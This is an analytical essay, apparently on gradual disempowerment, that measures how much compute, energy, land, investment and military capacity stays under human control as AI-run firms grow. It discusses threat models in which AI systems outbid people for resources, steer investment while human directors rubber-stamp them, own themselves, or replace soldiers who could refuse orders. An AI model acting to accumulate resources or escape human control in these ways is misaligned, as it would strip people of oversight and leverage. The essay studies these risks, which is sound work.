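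Local people may have more power over a data centre before it is built. Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 16 US data centres in 2025, with a combined value of $64 billion. A council can stop a proposed centre by refusing planning permission, without having to cut off its electricity and wait for its backup generators to run out. Once the centre is running and the town relies on its taxes, the council may find it much harder to object.

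### Who owns the world's AI computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter.

The companies that develop the leading models often own very little computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of how much they used in December 2025, in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

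| Developer | Computing power used (millions of H100s) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | SpaceX |

The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the running capacity, and OpenAI alone used 11%, though it owned almost no chips. The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and if new chips took six months to start running instead of three, the five developers' share would be about half.

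Renting can leave a company dependent on a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic decides what the chips compute, but xAI might be able to stop the work at short notice, depending on the contract. The local utility might be able to stop it whatever the contract said.

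Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, but outside investors may own part of a data centre, and lenders may have a claim on it as collateral. An American company may also build a data centre abroad, where the host government could seize it or cut its power.

People currently own and direct all these companies, so nearly all AI computing power is in the human-run sector. If the owners let AI systems decide what to run and whom to serve, that computing power could move to the AI-run sector without any change in ownership figures. Those figures would also not show how few people are involved, since people would own the chips whether five boards of directors controlled everything or every citizen held a share.

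Computing power is harder to add up than kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations it can perform per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. If one company owned a million H100s and another a million TPUv7s, the first would have about 30% of their combined computing power. For a task on which the two chips ran equally fast, its effective share would be 50%. Epoch AI acknowledges that a chip's usefulness depends on the task, so the unit involves a judgement about quality, much as a price index does.

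### Farms, brains and control rooms

Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land and about 70% of freshwater withdrawals, but it produces only about 4% of world GDP. Crops need a lot of land because sunlight is spread thinly, and much farmland is pasture that has few other uses. If better seeds let farmers grow the same amount of food on half the land, farming's share of land would fall sharply. As with energy, a large share can be a sign of low productivity. Farmers are politically powerful in some countries, but the area they farm is a poor predictor of their power.

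Farming also shows how much a resource share depends on what counts as the resource. The sunlight that falls on farmland carries hundreds of times as much energy as all the fuel and electricity people use. Energy statistics leave it out because nobody has to supply it. If they included it, farming would account for nearly all energy use, and the share used by the world's data centres would be negligible.

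The amount of land used for farming is more useful as a guide to what people could lose. If AI-run firms wanted vast areas for solar panels and could outbid people for them, most of the suitable land would have to come from farmers. But the danger to people would depend on how much food the remaining land could produce and what that food cost, and the human-run sector's share of land would measure neither.

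A sector's share of energy use can understate human control, because the brain uses little energy but directs a great deal. A lorry driver's brain runs on about 20 watts and controls an engine that can produce 300,000 watts. In a mine with driverless machines and human managers, the control room may use less than 1% of the electricity, but the managers decide how the rest is used.

AI systems can direct energy in the same way. The IEA estimates that well-established uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes and managing power grids, could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. That is more than seven times the energy all data centres used for all purposes in 2025. To achieve those savings, AI systems would direct even more energy than they saved.

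The obvious correction is to assign energy to whoever directs its use. Suppose an AI system that uses 5 units of electricity runs a factory that uses 95. Data-centre statistics would show an AI share of 5%, but the AI-run sector's share is 100% because AI runs the whole factory. This method accounts for controllers that use little energy themselves, but it requires knowing who makes the decisions in every factory, mine and office, which electricity meters don't record.

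### Which resource binds?

A resource binds when having more of it would let someone produce more. Suppose the total supply of energy in the two-sector example can't exceed 200 units, and a unit of AI output still takes 10 units of energy. If the human-run sector keeps its 90 units, the AI-run sector can use the remaining 110 to produce only 11 units of output. With the other 90, it could produce 9 more. AI-run firms would have a strong reason to outbid people for energy, and people who could refuse to sell it would have leverage.

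If the energy needed per unit of AI output falls tenfold, 100 units of AI output take 100 units of energy. The two sectors together use 190, so 10 are left over. The AI-run sector can achieve the hundredfold rise without taking energy from people, and people would gain little by withholding theirs. The human-run share is 45% when energy limits AI output and 47% when it doesn't, so the two cases can barely be told apart by the share alone.

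The tightest constraints on AI today include shortages of products that account for very little of total energy or land use. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and buyers face long waits. The agency also found from share prices that investors don't expect AI to lift the energy sector as a whole, because AI's demand is too small. But the share prices of turbine and electrical-equipment makers have become more closely tied to AI.

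Chips may run short before electricity does. A London Economics study cited by the World Resources Institute found that the United States would have to buy 90% of the world's semiconductor output for five years to equip all the data centres that developers had announced for the country by 2030. A human-run chip factory could therefore have more leverage over AI than a human-run power company that uses or supplies a thousand times as much energy.

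Since no single resource always binds, it is tempting to combine several into one total, but hectares and computer chips have no common physical unit. Suppose an economy has 100 fields and 100 racks of servers, and the human-run sector controls 80 of the fields and 10 of the racks. Its share of the combined total depends on what each is worth:

| Relative price | Human-run share of the total |
|---|---|
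| A rack costs ten times as much as a field | 16% |
| A rack and a field cost the same | 45% |
| A field costs ten times as much as a rack | 74% |

Prices now determine the answer, although physical units were supposed to make them unnecessary. As racks became cheaper, the human-run share would rise from 16% toward 74% even if no fields or racks changed hands. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting electricity, robots, investment and employment separately, because a single index could hide the differences between them.

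Market prices would also be a poor guide to leverage. Irrigation water is cheap in many places because one more litre is worth little to users who already have plenty. At those prices, a human-run water company might control a tiny share of an economy's resources by value, even if every power station and chip factory in the region would have to close without its water.

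## Share of investment

A sector's investment share is its part of spending on new productive capacity, such as machines, buildings and software. It is a better guide to what the sector will be able to produce in ten years than energy, land and computing shares, which describe an economy at one moment.

A sector's share of investment can mean its share of the capital that firms install, of the capital goods that firms produce, or of the decisions about what to build, and these shares can differ. Suppose a human-run hospital takes out a loan to buy a $1 million surgical robot from an AI-run factory, and an AI system at the hospital's bank chose this loan over a hundred others. The human-run sector installs the robot, but the AI-run sector produced it and had a large part in the decision to build it.

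Much capital is already produced in one country and installed in another. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) finds that about 90% of the equipment for American high-technology sectors comes from abroad, mainly from East Asia. Taiwan and South Korea do much of the work of equipping American data centres.

### From investment to future weight

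The share of new capital that goes to a sector determines where its share of all capital is heading. Let K be the economy's total capital at constant prices, and let k be the human-run sector's share of it. Net investment is new capital minus what wears out. If K grows at an annual rate g, net investment is gK a year.

The human-run sector receives a share i of that, or igK. To keep its share of capital at k, it would need kgK. Dividing the difference by K gives the change in its share:

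dk/dt = g(i − k)

The human-run sector's share of capital (k) moves toward its share of net investment (i), and it moves faster when total capital grows faster. If i and the growth rate of total capital (g) stay constant, the gap between k and i after t years is proportional to e^(−gt), so it halves every 0.69/g years.

If the two-sector example starts with 100 units of capital, 90 of them in the human-run sector, and that sector receives 40% of net investment, its share of capital falls from 90% toward 40%. If total capital grows 3% a year, the share takes about 23 years to reach 65%, which is halfway to 40%, and 54 years to reach 50%. At 30% growth, it takes about 2.3 and 5.4 years.

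The human-run sector's capital still grows. At 3% growth, the economy adds 3 units of capital in the first year, and 1.2 of them go to the human-run sector, increasing its capital by 1.3%. People could have more hospitals and workshops every year even as the sector's share of total capital fell by more than half.

Official investment figures are usually gross, so they include the replacement of worn-out capital, which can hide the change. Suppose human-run capital wears out at 5% a year and AI-run capital at 20%. In the first year, the human-run sector spends 4.5 on replacement and 1.2 on growth, while the AI-run sector spends 2 on replacement and 1.8 on growth. The human-run sector then accounts for 60% of gross investment but 40% of net investment.

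Differences in lifespan this large are realistic. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of technology companies' capital spending, quotes Google as saying that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, parts of which last up to 40 years.

The equation also assumes that existing capital stays in its sector. In the first year at 3% growth, new investment lowers the human-run share by about 1.5 percentage points. If AI systems took over the management of human-run firms that held 2% of the economy's capital, the share would fall by 2 points even with no new investment.

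### Machines that build machines

Most growth models treat output as a single substance that people can either consume or turn into capital, always at the same price. In the essay for Forethought that contains the labour-share example, Trammell gives consumption and capital separate equations:

benefit from consumption = u((1 − s)K, L)

change in K = sAK − δK

Here K is the number of machines, L is again human work, and the function u turns the two into benefit. A fraction s of the machines builds more machines, and the rest serve consumers. Each machine in the first group can make A new machines a year, and a fraction δ of all machines wears out. Human work appears in the first equation but not in the second.

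Trammell leaves it out on the grounds that hardly anyone cares who worked deep in a supply chain. Audiences may insist on a human violinist, but few would ask whether a person built the machine that cut the screws for their seats.

Suppose half the machines build new machines, one each per year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by 40% a year. The table uses the same tastes as the labour-share example, with human work fixed at 1. Owners put each machine to whichever use pays more, so a new machine costs the same as a year of a machine's service to consumers.

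| Year | Machines | New machines built | Investment's share of spending | Human work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 13% | 74% |
| 3 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 1.4% | 97% |
| 4 | 27.4 | 13.7 | 0.04% | 99.9% |

By the fourth year, nearly all spending goes to human work, but people produce none of the new capital. Half the machines are still building more machines, and output of new machines has nearly tripled. Investment has still fallen to almost nothing as a share of spending, because the price of a machine relative to human work has fallen by a factor of about 6,000, which far outweighs the increase in output.

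The nominal investment share can therefore badly understate how much capacity machines are adding. New uses for machines would slow the fall in their price, just as new uses for computers have slowed the fall in computing's share of spending.

Today's economy is far from fitting the second equation. Trammell told Patel that capital accounts for only about half the value of American computers and electronics, once suppliers' work is included. People still do much of the work of making machines, so even a factory with no workers relies on human help to make capital. If people remained necessary somewhere in the supply chain, the stock of machines would grow more slowly, and machines would stay scarce and valuable for longer.

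A partial version of the loop already exists in software. Bontadini and colleagues model an AI-producing sector that uses AI to write code and develop new models, which lowers the relative price of AI capital and encourages firms to accumulate more of it. In the model's long run, this price falls at roughly the difference between productivity growth in the AI-producing sector and in the sectors that use AI. A fast fall in price would therefore suggest that machines were getting better at making machines, even if it also held down the sector's share of spending.

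Recent hardware prices have not followed that pattern. Fiori and colleagues report that quality-adjusted import prices for computers and semiconductors fell for decades until 2019 but are now rising. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) reports that computer import prices rose about 15% more than software prices over the past year. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) shows the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing falling steeply with each release. The import prices cover many ordinary computers and chips as well as the newest AI hardware. Whether current spending overstates or understates the growth in capacity depends on which of these series is more accurate.

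### Savers who never have enough

People with the tastes in the table would have little reason to keep using half their machines to build more machines, because they would soon have all the machine-made goods they wanted. People who always wanted more would keep investing, and over time they could come to own most of the economy.

Suppose two people start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on it. One saves a fifth of that income and the other saves four-fifths, so their wealth grows by 2% and 8% a year. After 50 years, the higher saver owns 95% of their combined wealth. If the higher saver had started with only 1% of the total, reaching half would take about 80 years. With a 30% return, it would take about 29 years from the same start.

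Keen savers then have a growing influence on what gets built. Trammell's example is a utilitarian donor who would pay to create happy artificial minds. Suppose the donor values each machine used for this at a constant 0.5 units of benefit. Under the tastes in the table, one more unit of machine-made goods for personal use is worth less than 0.5 once the donor has three units. A donor with 100 machines would therefore use three for personal consumption and 97 for artificial minds. If everyone had these preferences, human work would receive less than 1% of spending.

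The motive could be charitable, but Trammell also mentions people who want to live longer, explore space, spread a religion or rank first in wealth. Two people competing to own more machines could be enough to push capital's share of income toward 100%, once machines can be made without human labour. Patel added that selection would favour investment, because future AI systems and firms that put their resources into growth will come to make up more of the economy than those that spend on human performers.

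Imas disagreed, arguing that people usually get enough of most things and then want admiration. The industrialists of the past, for example, accumulated fortunes and then built libraries. Imas also argued that satiation should lower the return on capital, so the rich would have less reason to invest and would spend more, including on other people's work.

Trammell accepted that the return could be low in one sense even if machines multiplied quickly. If each machine became 100 machines within a year but the price of a machine fell by 99%, an investor could buy no more concert tickets than at the start. That would discourage anyone saving for concerts, but someone who wanted the machines themselves would have 100 times as many.

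Death is a more serious obstacle. In the example at 10%, a saver who starts with 1% of the wealth needs 80 years to catch up, and few people manage a fortune for that long. Heirs may squander the money, or foundations may give it away. Patel suggested another reason why the great fortunes of a century ago don't dominate today: before index funds, it was hard to grow wealth even as fast as the economy, because a few companies produced most of the gains and an heir could easily miss them.

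Each of these obstacles could weaken. Faster growth would let a keen saver catch up within a lifetime, and a trust or an AI-run firm could last indefinitely. Imas agreed that a great deal would change if people could live forever, and that someone who wanted accumulation for its own sake would behave as Trammell and Patel described. Imas had no reply to the possibility that a few such exceptions would be enough.

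Imas's evidence covers what most people do with money, but the argument requires only that a few people behave differently and keep doing so. Whether they could do so depends on inheritance law, taxes and how long trusts may last, so governments could still prevent the outcome.

### AI capital spending now

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of American AI investment. Spending on data centres and their computers and communications equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. All other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Data centres and their equipment therefore make up about 13% of private investment.

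The 2.5% includes computers and network equipment unrelated to AI. One way to exclude them is to extend the 2015–2022 trend and attribute only spending above it to the boom, which leaves 1.3% of GDP by Furman's estimate. Epoch AI, which applies a similar method to computers, warns that it can overstate AI spending if some of the extra spending is on ordinary equipment, or understate it if firms are buying fewer ordinary computers than the trend implies.

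Wider definitions give much larger figures. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) counts all information-processing equipment and software along with data-centre construction, and finds that together they made up a third of business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. Data-centre construction alone made up 1%.

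Fitzgerald's tally of company accounts puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and their planned spending for all of 2026 at $720–740 billion. Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would come to $840 billion, which matches Furman's figure only by coincidence. The companies' totals include spending abroad and on things like warehouses, while Furman's figure covers every firm investing in the United States. Soto and colleagues add that company totals increasingly miss data centres that the companies lease.

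Investment growth is also uneven. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, compared with 12.7% for business investment as a whole, according to the first official estimate, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Investment in housing fell. Furman finds that, after adjusting for costs, factory construction fell by 22% over the past year and office construction by 13%.

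In November BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because investment was higher than first estimated. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were both revised up, and that their effects on GDP growth roughly offset each other. Furman estimates that the AI buildout alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. GDP growth is therefore a poor guide to how much AI capital a country is installing.

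AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but the third-quarter figures stop at September, and the first national accounts for the fourth quarter are not due until 2027. Fitzgerald's October tally shows only one reduction, of $5 billion at Microsoft, and suppliers' delays caused it. All four companies set out their plans before the November losses.

Lower share prices could still reduce investment, because the companies now have less cash to spend. The four had $62 billion left over in the past year after capital spending, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. If they have to borrow or sell shares to keep building, investors' doubts will matter more. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which would make a sudden stop difficult.

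Most estimates of the damage from an AI bust concern GDP. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) considers a $3 trillion fall in the value of American shares and cites research in which households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, which would cut their spending by about $81 billion a year. In Furman's simulation, which uses the Federal Reserve's model, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year if the data-centre boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear. The effect on the investment share would be larger, because the extra 1.3% of GDP now going into data centres would be gone.

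For now, almost all of this investment is in the human-run sector. If AI systems took over the data centres and kept receiving 13% of net investment, their share of capital would level off at 13%. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a Brookings scenario in which American AI infrastructure averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032. With other private investment at 16.1% of GDP, that would be about 18% of all private investment. Both figures are far below the 60% that the AI-run sector receives in the worked case. To reach 60%, AI systems would have to run ordinary firms as well as data centres.

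### Who controls the capital?

Human ownership of the machines could make all of this unimportant, since owners can replace an AI manager, as the pension fund's trustees could at their factory. How far it does depends on who holds legal title, who has the votes and who makes the daily decisions.

A company legally owns its servers, while its shareholders have a claim on its profits and usually a vote. Votes can be distributed very differently from profits. If a founder owns 10% of the shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one, the founder has 53% of the votes and can outvote the other owners, who are entitled to 90% of the profits.

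Votes of this kind can redirect a great deal of capital. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, as Meta's controlling shareholder, could have the company pay out its profits as dividends and spend the money on consumption, but prefers to have it build more data centres. One person's decision therefore directly affects the investment share. The objection is right in this case that a human controls the capital, though Meta's other shareholders mostly don't.

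Daily decisions are harder to assess. Suppose an AI system manages a company that invests $10 billion a year in 1,000 projects. The directors review the ten largest, worth $6 billion, and the system approves the rest. People make 1% of the decisions by number and at most 60% by value. But if the directors see only the system's own forecasts and have approved every project for five years, they are like the nurse who signs whatever the system recommends, and the share that people really decide is closer to zero.

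Owners who dislike the results can still vote for change, but that takes time. Suppose shareholders need three years to notice a problem, replace the board and redirect the spending. In the worked case, the human-run sector's share of capital falls over those years from 90% to 86% if capital grows at 3% a year, and to 60% if it grows at 30%. The same voting rights are therefore much less useful in the faster economy. Some of what the company built in the meantime may also be hard to sell or convert.

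Owners who use their votes to keep human managers may also see their wealth grow more slowly than other owners' if AI-run firms earn more, just as the less keen saver fell behind the keener one. Over several decades, the owners who cared most about human control could end up with few of the votes. A law requiring human control of every firm would avoid this, because no owner would gain by giving it up first.

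All of these arguments assume that the final owner is human. Trammell and Patel also discussed a self-copying spacecraft that owns itself and is legally a person. It would invest without any human shareholder, and nobody could vote to make it stop.

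## Share of military capacity

A shareholder who votes to replace an AI manager relies on a court to uphold the vote, and on the police if the manager ignores the court. Property and spending power have value only while someone enforces the owner's rights, so a sector's share of wealth or spending doesn't measure how secure that wealth is.

A government can freeze its own citizens' money, just as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Russia still owned the money but could no longer spend it. The force a government needs to do this may cost very little compared with what it can take. In the two-sector example, the human-run sector could receive 99% of spending and lose it all to whoever commanded a force that cost 1% of the total. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put world military spending at 2.5% of world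 GDP in 2024.

### Force that people could withhold

Asking who makes the operating decisions is not a strict enough test for military capacity, because one general with an obedient robot army makes all the decisions and needs nobody's help. The human-run part of military capacity is therefore the part that nobody could use without people's cooperation. If M is what a force can do when everyone cooperates, and M₀ is what it could still do if people refused, then:

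human-run share = 1 − M₀ / M

Any figure for the human-run share of military capacity needs a stated time period. Suppose an army has 100 armed drones, of which 80 need a human pilot and 20 can fly and fire alone. If every drone also needs a human mechanic after a week of flying, the human-run share is 80% in the first week and 100% in the second.

Even when a high share of military capacity depends on people, they may not have a veto. If 15 drones are enough to seize the capital, a force with 20 that fly without pilots can do it even if every pilot refuses. The number of people whose help is needed matters too. An army that can't move without 50,000 soldiers and one that can't move without five technicians both score 100%, but a ruler would find it much easier to bribe or frighten five people.

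The effect of refusing an order to use force depends heavily on who refuses. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the KGB's Alpha Group declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup's leaders had no time to find another unit, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general in command of the 38th Army, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities easily replaced him, and the army cleared the square.

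A rule that a person must approve every strike raises the human-run share only if the weapon can't fire without the approval. If the requirement exists only in the software settings, whoever can change the settings can remove it. Counting approvals would also tempt commanders to inflate the number, and an army judged by its rate of human approval could assign a clerk to approve every strike without reviewing it. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used enemy body counts as a main measure of performance in Vietnam, with perverse effects on how troops behaved.

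### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe states as having depended on their citizens to staff the economy and the civil service, pay taxes and fight wars. Even a dictatorship needed people to staff its secret police. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the groups it recruits from risks a coup, or soldiers standing aside while someone else overthrows it. Soldiers and police can also refuse a particular order. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grows large enough to matter. Rulers would have another reason to automate, because AI systems that stay under control don't build power bases of their own or challenge orders out of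 conviction.

Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence "rentier states", which fund themselves with oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its army and elites, and people who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics. But the evidence is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway, which already had strong institutions, stayed democratic after it found oil.

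A government that depends on soldiers can still treat its people badly, as Hitler and Stalin did despite needing mass armies. This dependence seems more likely to limit the worst a government can do than to explain why some governments are good. Even rentier states still need human soldiers, so they provide no evidence of what happens when a government no longer needs them.

Replacing soldiers with AI also changes the chance that anyone refuses an order. Suppose each of 10,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. If they decide independently, about 1,000 will refuse, so the government can expect resistance. If 10,000 robots instead run copies of one AI model that has a 10% chance of refusing, and every copy makes the same decision, there is a 90% chance that none will refuse. Developers could train the model to reject unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably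 than frightened conscripts, but this restraint would depend on whoever controlled the training.

### Testing size against outcomes

International relations has done more than any other field to test whether measures of size predict who prevails. Its standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online political science textbook, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world total for these six components. A country with 30% of the world's military spending, 18% of its energy consumption and 6% of each of the other four would score 12%.

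Researchers usually compare two countries using the capability ratio, which is one country's capability score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing". Most disputes end without a clear winner, so always predicting stalemate would usually be right, and predictions based on the ratio are hardly more accurate.

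They then trained a set of machine-learning models on the same data to estimate how much weight to give each component. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates how likely each side is to win if the two countries fight. It predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. Carroll and Kenkel also reran 18 earlier studies that had used the standard measure as a control. Replacing that measure with DOE scores usually improved the fit, including on data held back from the models.

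The raw figures were therefore more informative than the index made from them. Their predictions were ten times better, but the index predicted almost nothing, so they were still far from reliable. The weights also come from disputes between states with human armies, so there is no reason to expect them to hold for a force without soldiers.

CINC itself would be a very poor measure there, because an AI-run force has no personnel, no population and no city dwellers. Even if it had all the world's military spending, steel and energy, the people facing it would have 100% of the other three components and a score of 50%. The textbook chapter reports that the various measures of national power correlate strongly, so choosing one over another seldom changes a study's results much. They probably correlate because states with more people also tend to have more soldiers, steel and energy. Between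 people and AI systems, one side could have more people and soldiers while the other has more steel and energy.

The chapter also examines who starts conflicts, using pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and controlling for distance, major-power status and years of peace. In the fitted model, a country with a tenfold lead in CINC has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than an equally matched one. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. When the same analysis is run without regard to who started the fight, lopsided pairs fight less often than evenly matched ones. The two results support rival theories, but in both cases the predicted effect of relative power on the chance of conflict is negligible.

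These weak results don't show that force is unimportant. A country that expects to lose may give way before any dispute begins, which would keep the cases where power worked best out of the data. Kitchen notes that although the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, few people would conclude that it was the weaker country.

The benefits a country gets from the existing order may matter as much to the risk of conflict as its strength. In a replication of a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues, Carroll and Kenkel found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has most of the power. If something similar held inside a country, the danger would be greatest when a group had great military strength but received few benefits. A measure of military share would capture the group's strength but not its benefits.

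### What is left after upkeep

One problem with indices such as CINC is that they count resources a country has already committed. A billion poor farmers, for example, produce a great deal but eat most of it. *The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) proposed measuring net resources, which are a country's assets minus liabilities such as the cost of feeding, policing and protecting its people.

Since no one has full accounts of those costs, Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. Angus Maddison's historical estimates show that in 1870, a decade after Britain had won its second war against China, China's economy was almost twice the size of Britain's, but British income per person was six times as high. Beckley's product therefore puts Britain ahead by about three to one. Beckley also compared the product with GDP and CINC across two centuries of wars and disputes,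 and found that it predicted the winners more often. *Correspondence* (Pomeroy and Beckley 2019) contains Caleb Pomeroy's reply to the proposal and Beckley's answer.

The product is a crude approximation of net resources. Doubling a country's population at the same income doubles its score, and doubling everyone's income quadruples it, but the idea of net resources doesn't require those exact ratios. *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020), by Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz, uses a measure closer to the idea. This measure, surplus domestic product, is GDP minus the cost of keeping the whole population at bare subsistence.

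Suppose country A has 100 million people who earn $2,000 a year each, country B has 10 million who earn $15,000 each, and subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | A's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 10 million | 91% |
| GDP | $200 billion | $150 billion | 57% |
| GDP above subsistence | $100 billion | $140 billion | 42% |
| GDP × GDP per person (index) | 400 | 2,250 | 15% |

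Country A is stronger on the first two measures and weaker on the last two. Beckley applied this reasoning to modern China and concluded that gross figures hide its weaknesses.

The surplus is the easiest of these measures to apply to people and AI systems, because Beckley's product requires dividing by population and an AI-run sector has none. In the second year of the two-sector example, with a tenfold gain in efficiency, people use 90 units of energy and the AI-run sector uses 100, so the human-run share of energy use is 47%. If people need 70 of their units for food, heating and hospitals, and the AI-run sector needs 20 to keep its existing machines working, people have 20 units to spare for a conflict and the AI-run sector has 80. The human-run share of the surplus is then 20%.

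People have to keep eating in a crisis, but an AI-run firm can switch off half its servers and restart them later. A surplus measure that treated both kinds of upkeep as fixed would still overstate the human share.

### Soviet roubles and Chinese soldiers

Military budgets record what a country spends on force, but the same forces can look large or small depending on the prices used.

In the 1970s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated Soviet defence spending by counting tanks, ships, aircraft and troops and multiplying each count by an estimated rouble price. In *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles, 1970–1975* (1976), the agency said its prices had been much too low. It roughly doubled its spending estimate and raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%.

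When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending, its count of the forces hardly changed. If a thousand tanks cost 200,000 roubles each instead of 100,000, the army has the same thousand tanks and the country has given up twice as much to get them. The revision was evidence that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had thought. Someone who took spending as a measure of strength would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet military was twice as strong as previously believed.

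The agency also estimated what it would cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet forces at American prices. This method showed the Soviet Union outspending America by about 40% in the mid-1970s. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected in *Are the Soviets Really Outspending the U.S. on Defense?* (1980) that the method priced millions of poorly paid conscripts at American wages. When the US Army raised its pay, the estimated cost of the Soviet army also increased.

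Prices can reverse the ranking of two countries. For example, one country might have 4 units of soldiers and 1.5 of weapons, while its rival has 2 of each.

| Prices used | First country's forces | Rival's forces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers 10, weapons 10 | 55 | 40 | 1.38 |
| Soldiers 2, weapons 10 | 23 | 24 | 0.96 |

The first country is 38% ahead when measured at the prices of the country where soldiers are expensive, and 4% behind at the prices of the country where they are cheap. The result depends on which country's prices are used, just as a comparison of real output between two years depends on the base year.

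Comparing Chinese and American military spending raises the same difficulty today. SIPRI estimated that in 2024 China spent $314 billion on its military, or 12% of the world total, and the United States spent $997 billion, or 37%. Those figures use market exchange rates, which make a Chinese soldier's pay look very low. In *The Real Military Balance* (2022), Peter Robertson calculated exchange rates specifically for military spending. He divided each budget into personnel, operations and equipment, estimated relative prices for each, and combined them. Using these rates raises China's spending relative to America's and its share of the world total.

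If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much military capacity in China as in the United States, China's 2024 budget would be worth $471 billion, or 47% of the American budget instead of 31%. Its share of world spending would rise from 12% to about 16% if no other country's figures changed. Adjusting for purchasing power would also raise India's and Russia's figures, however, so China's share would rise by less.

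Any such correction has to assume something about quality. If a Chinese soldier and an American soldier count as equal, lower Chinese pay buys the same capacity for less money. If the American has better training and combat experience, the real saving is smaller. Automation would reduce this problem, because an autonomous drone costs about the same wherever its owner lives. But it would make another problem worse, because statisticians would have to decide how much better this year's drone was than last year's.

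Military spending is a flawed measure of capability, even after correcting for prices. Kitchen notes that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all increase a military budget without adding any capability. GDP can also mislead. When Nigeria updated its statistics in 2014, its measured GDP rose by 89% overnight, and any formula based on GDP would have rated the country almost twice as powerful.

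Annual budgets also leave out weapons bought in earlier years. Suppose an established army has 100 units of weapons and adds 10 a year, while a new AI-run force starts with none and adds 20. The new force makes 67% of each year's purchases, but it needs ten years to match the army's stock. It may need much less time to match the army's strength if old weapons are useless against new ones.

### Contest goods

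Spending on most machine-made goods could shrink as machines multiply, because people get enough of those goods, but weapons may be an exception. In an essay for Forethought, Trammell describes "contest goods", whose value depends on how much their owner has relative to others. Military equipment is the clearest case, and Trammell's other examples include hacking tools, legal services and marketing.

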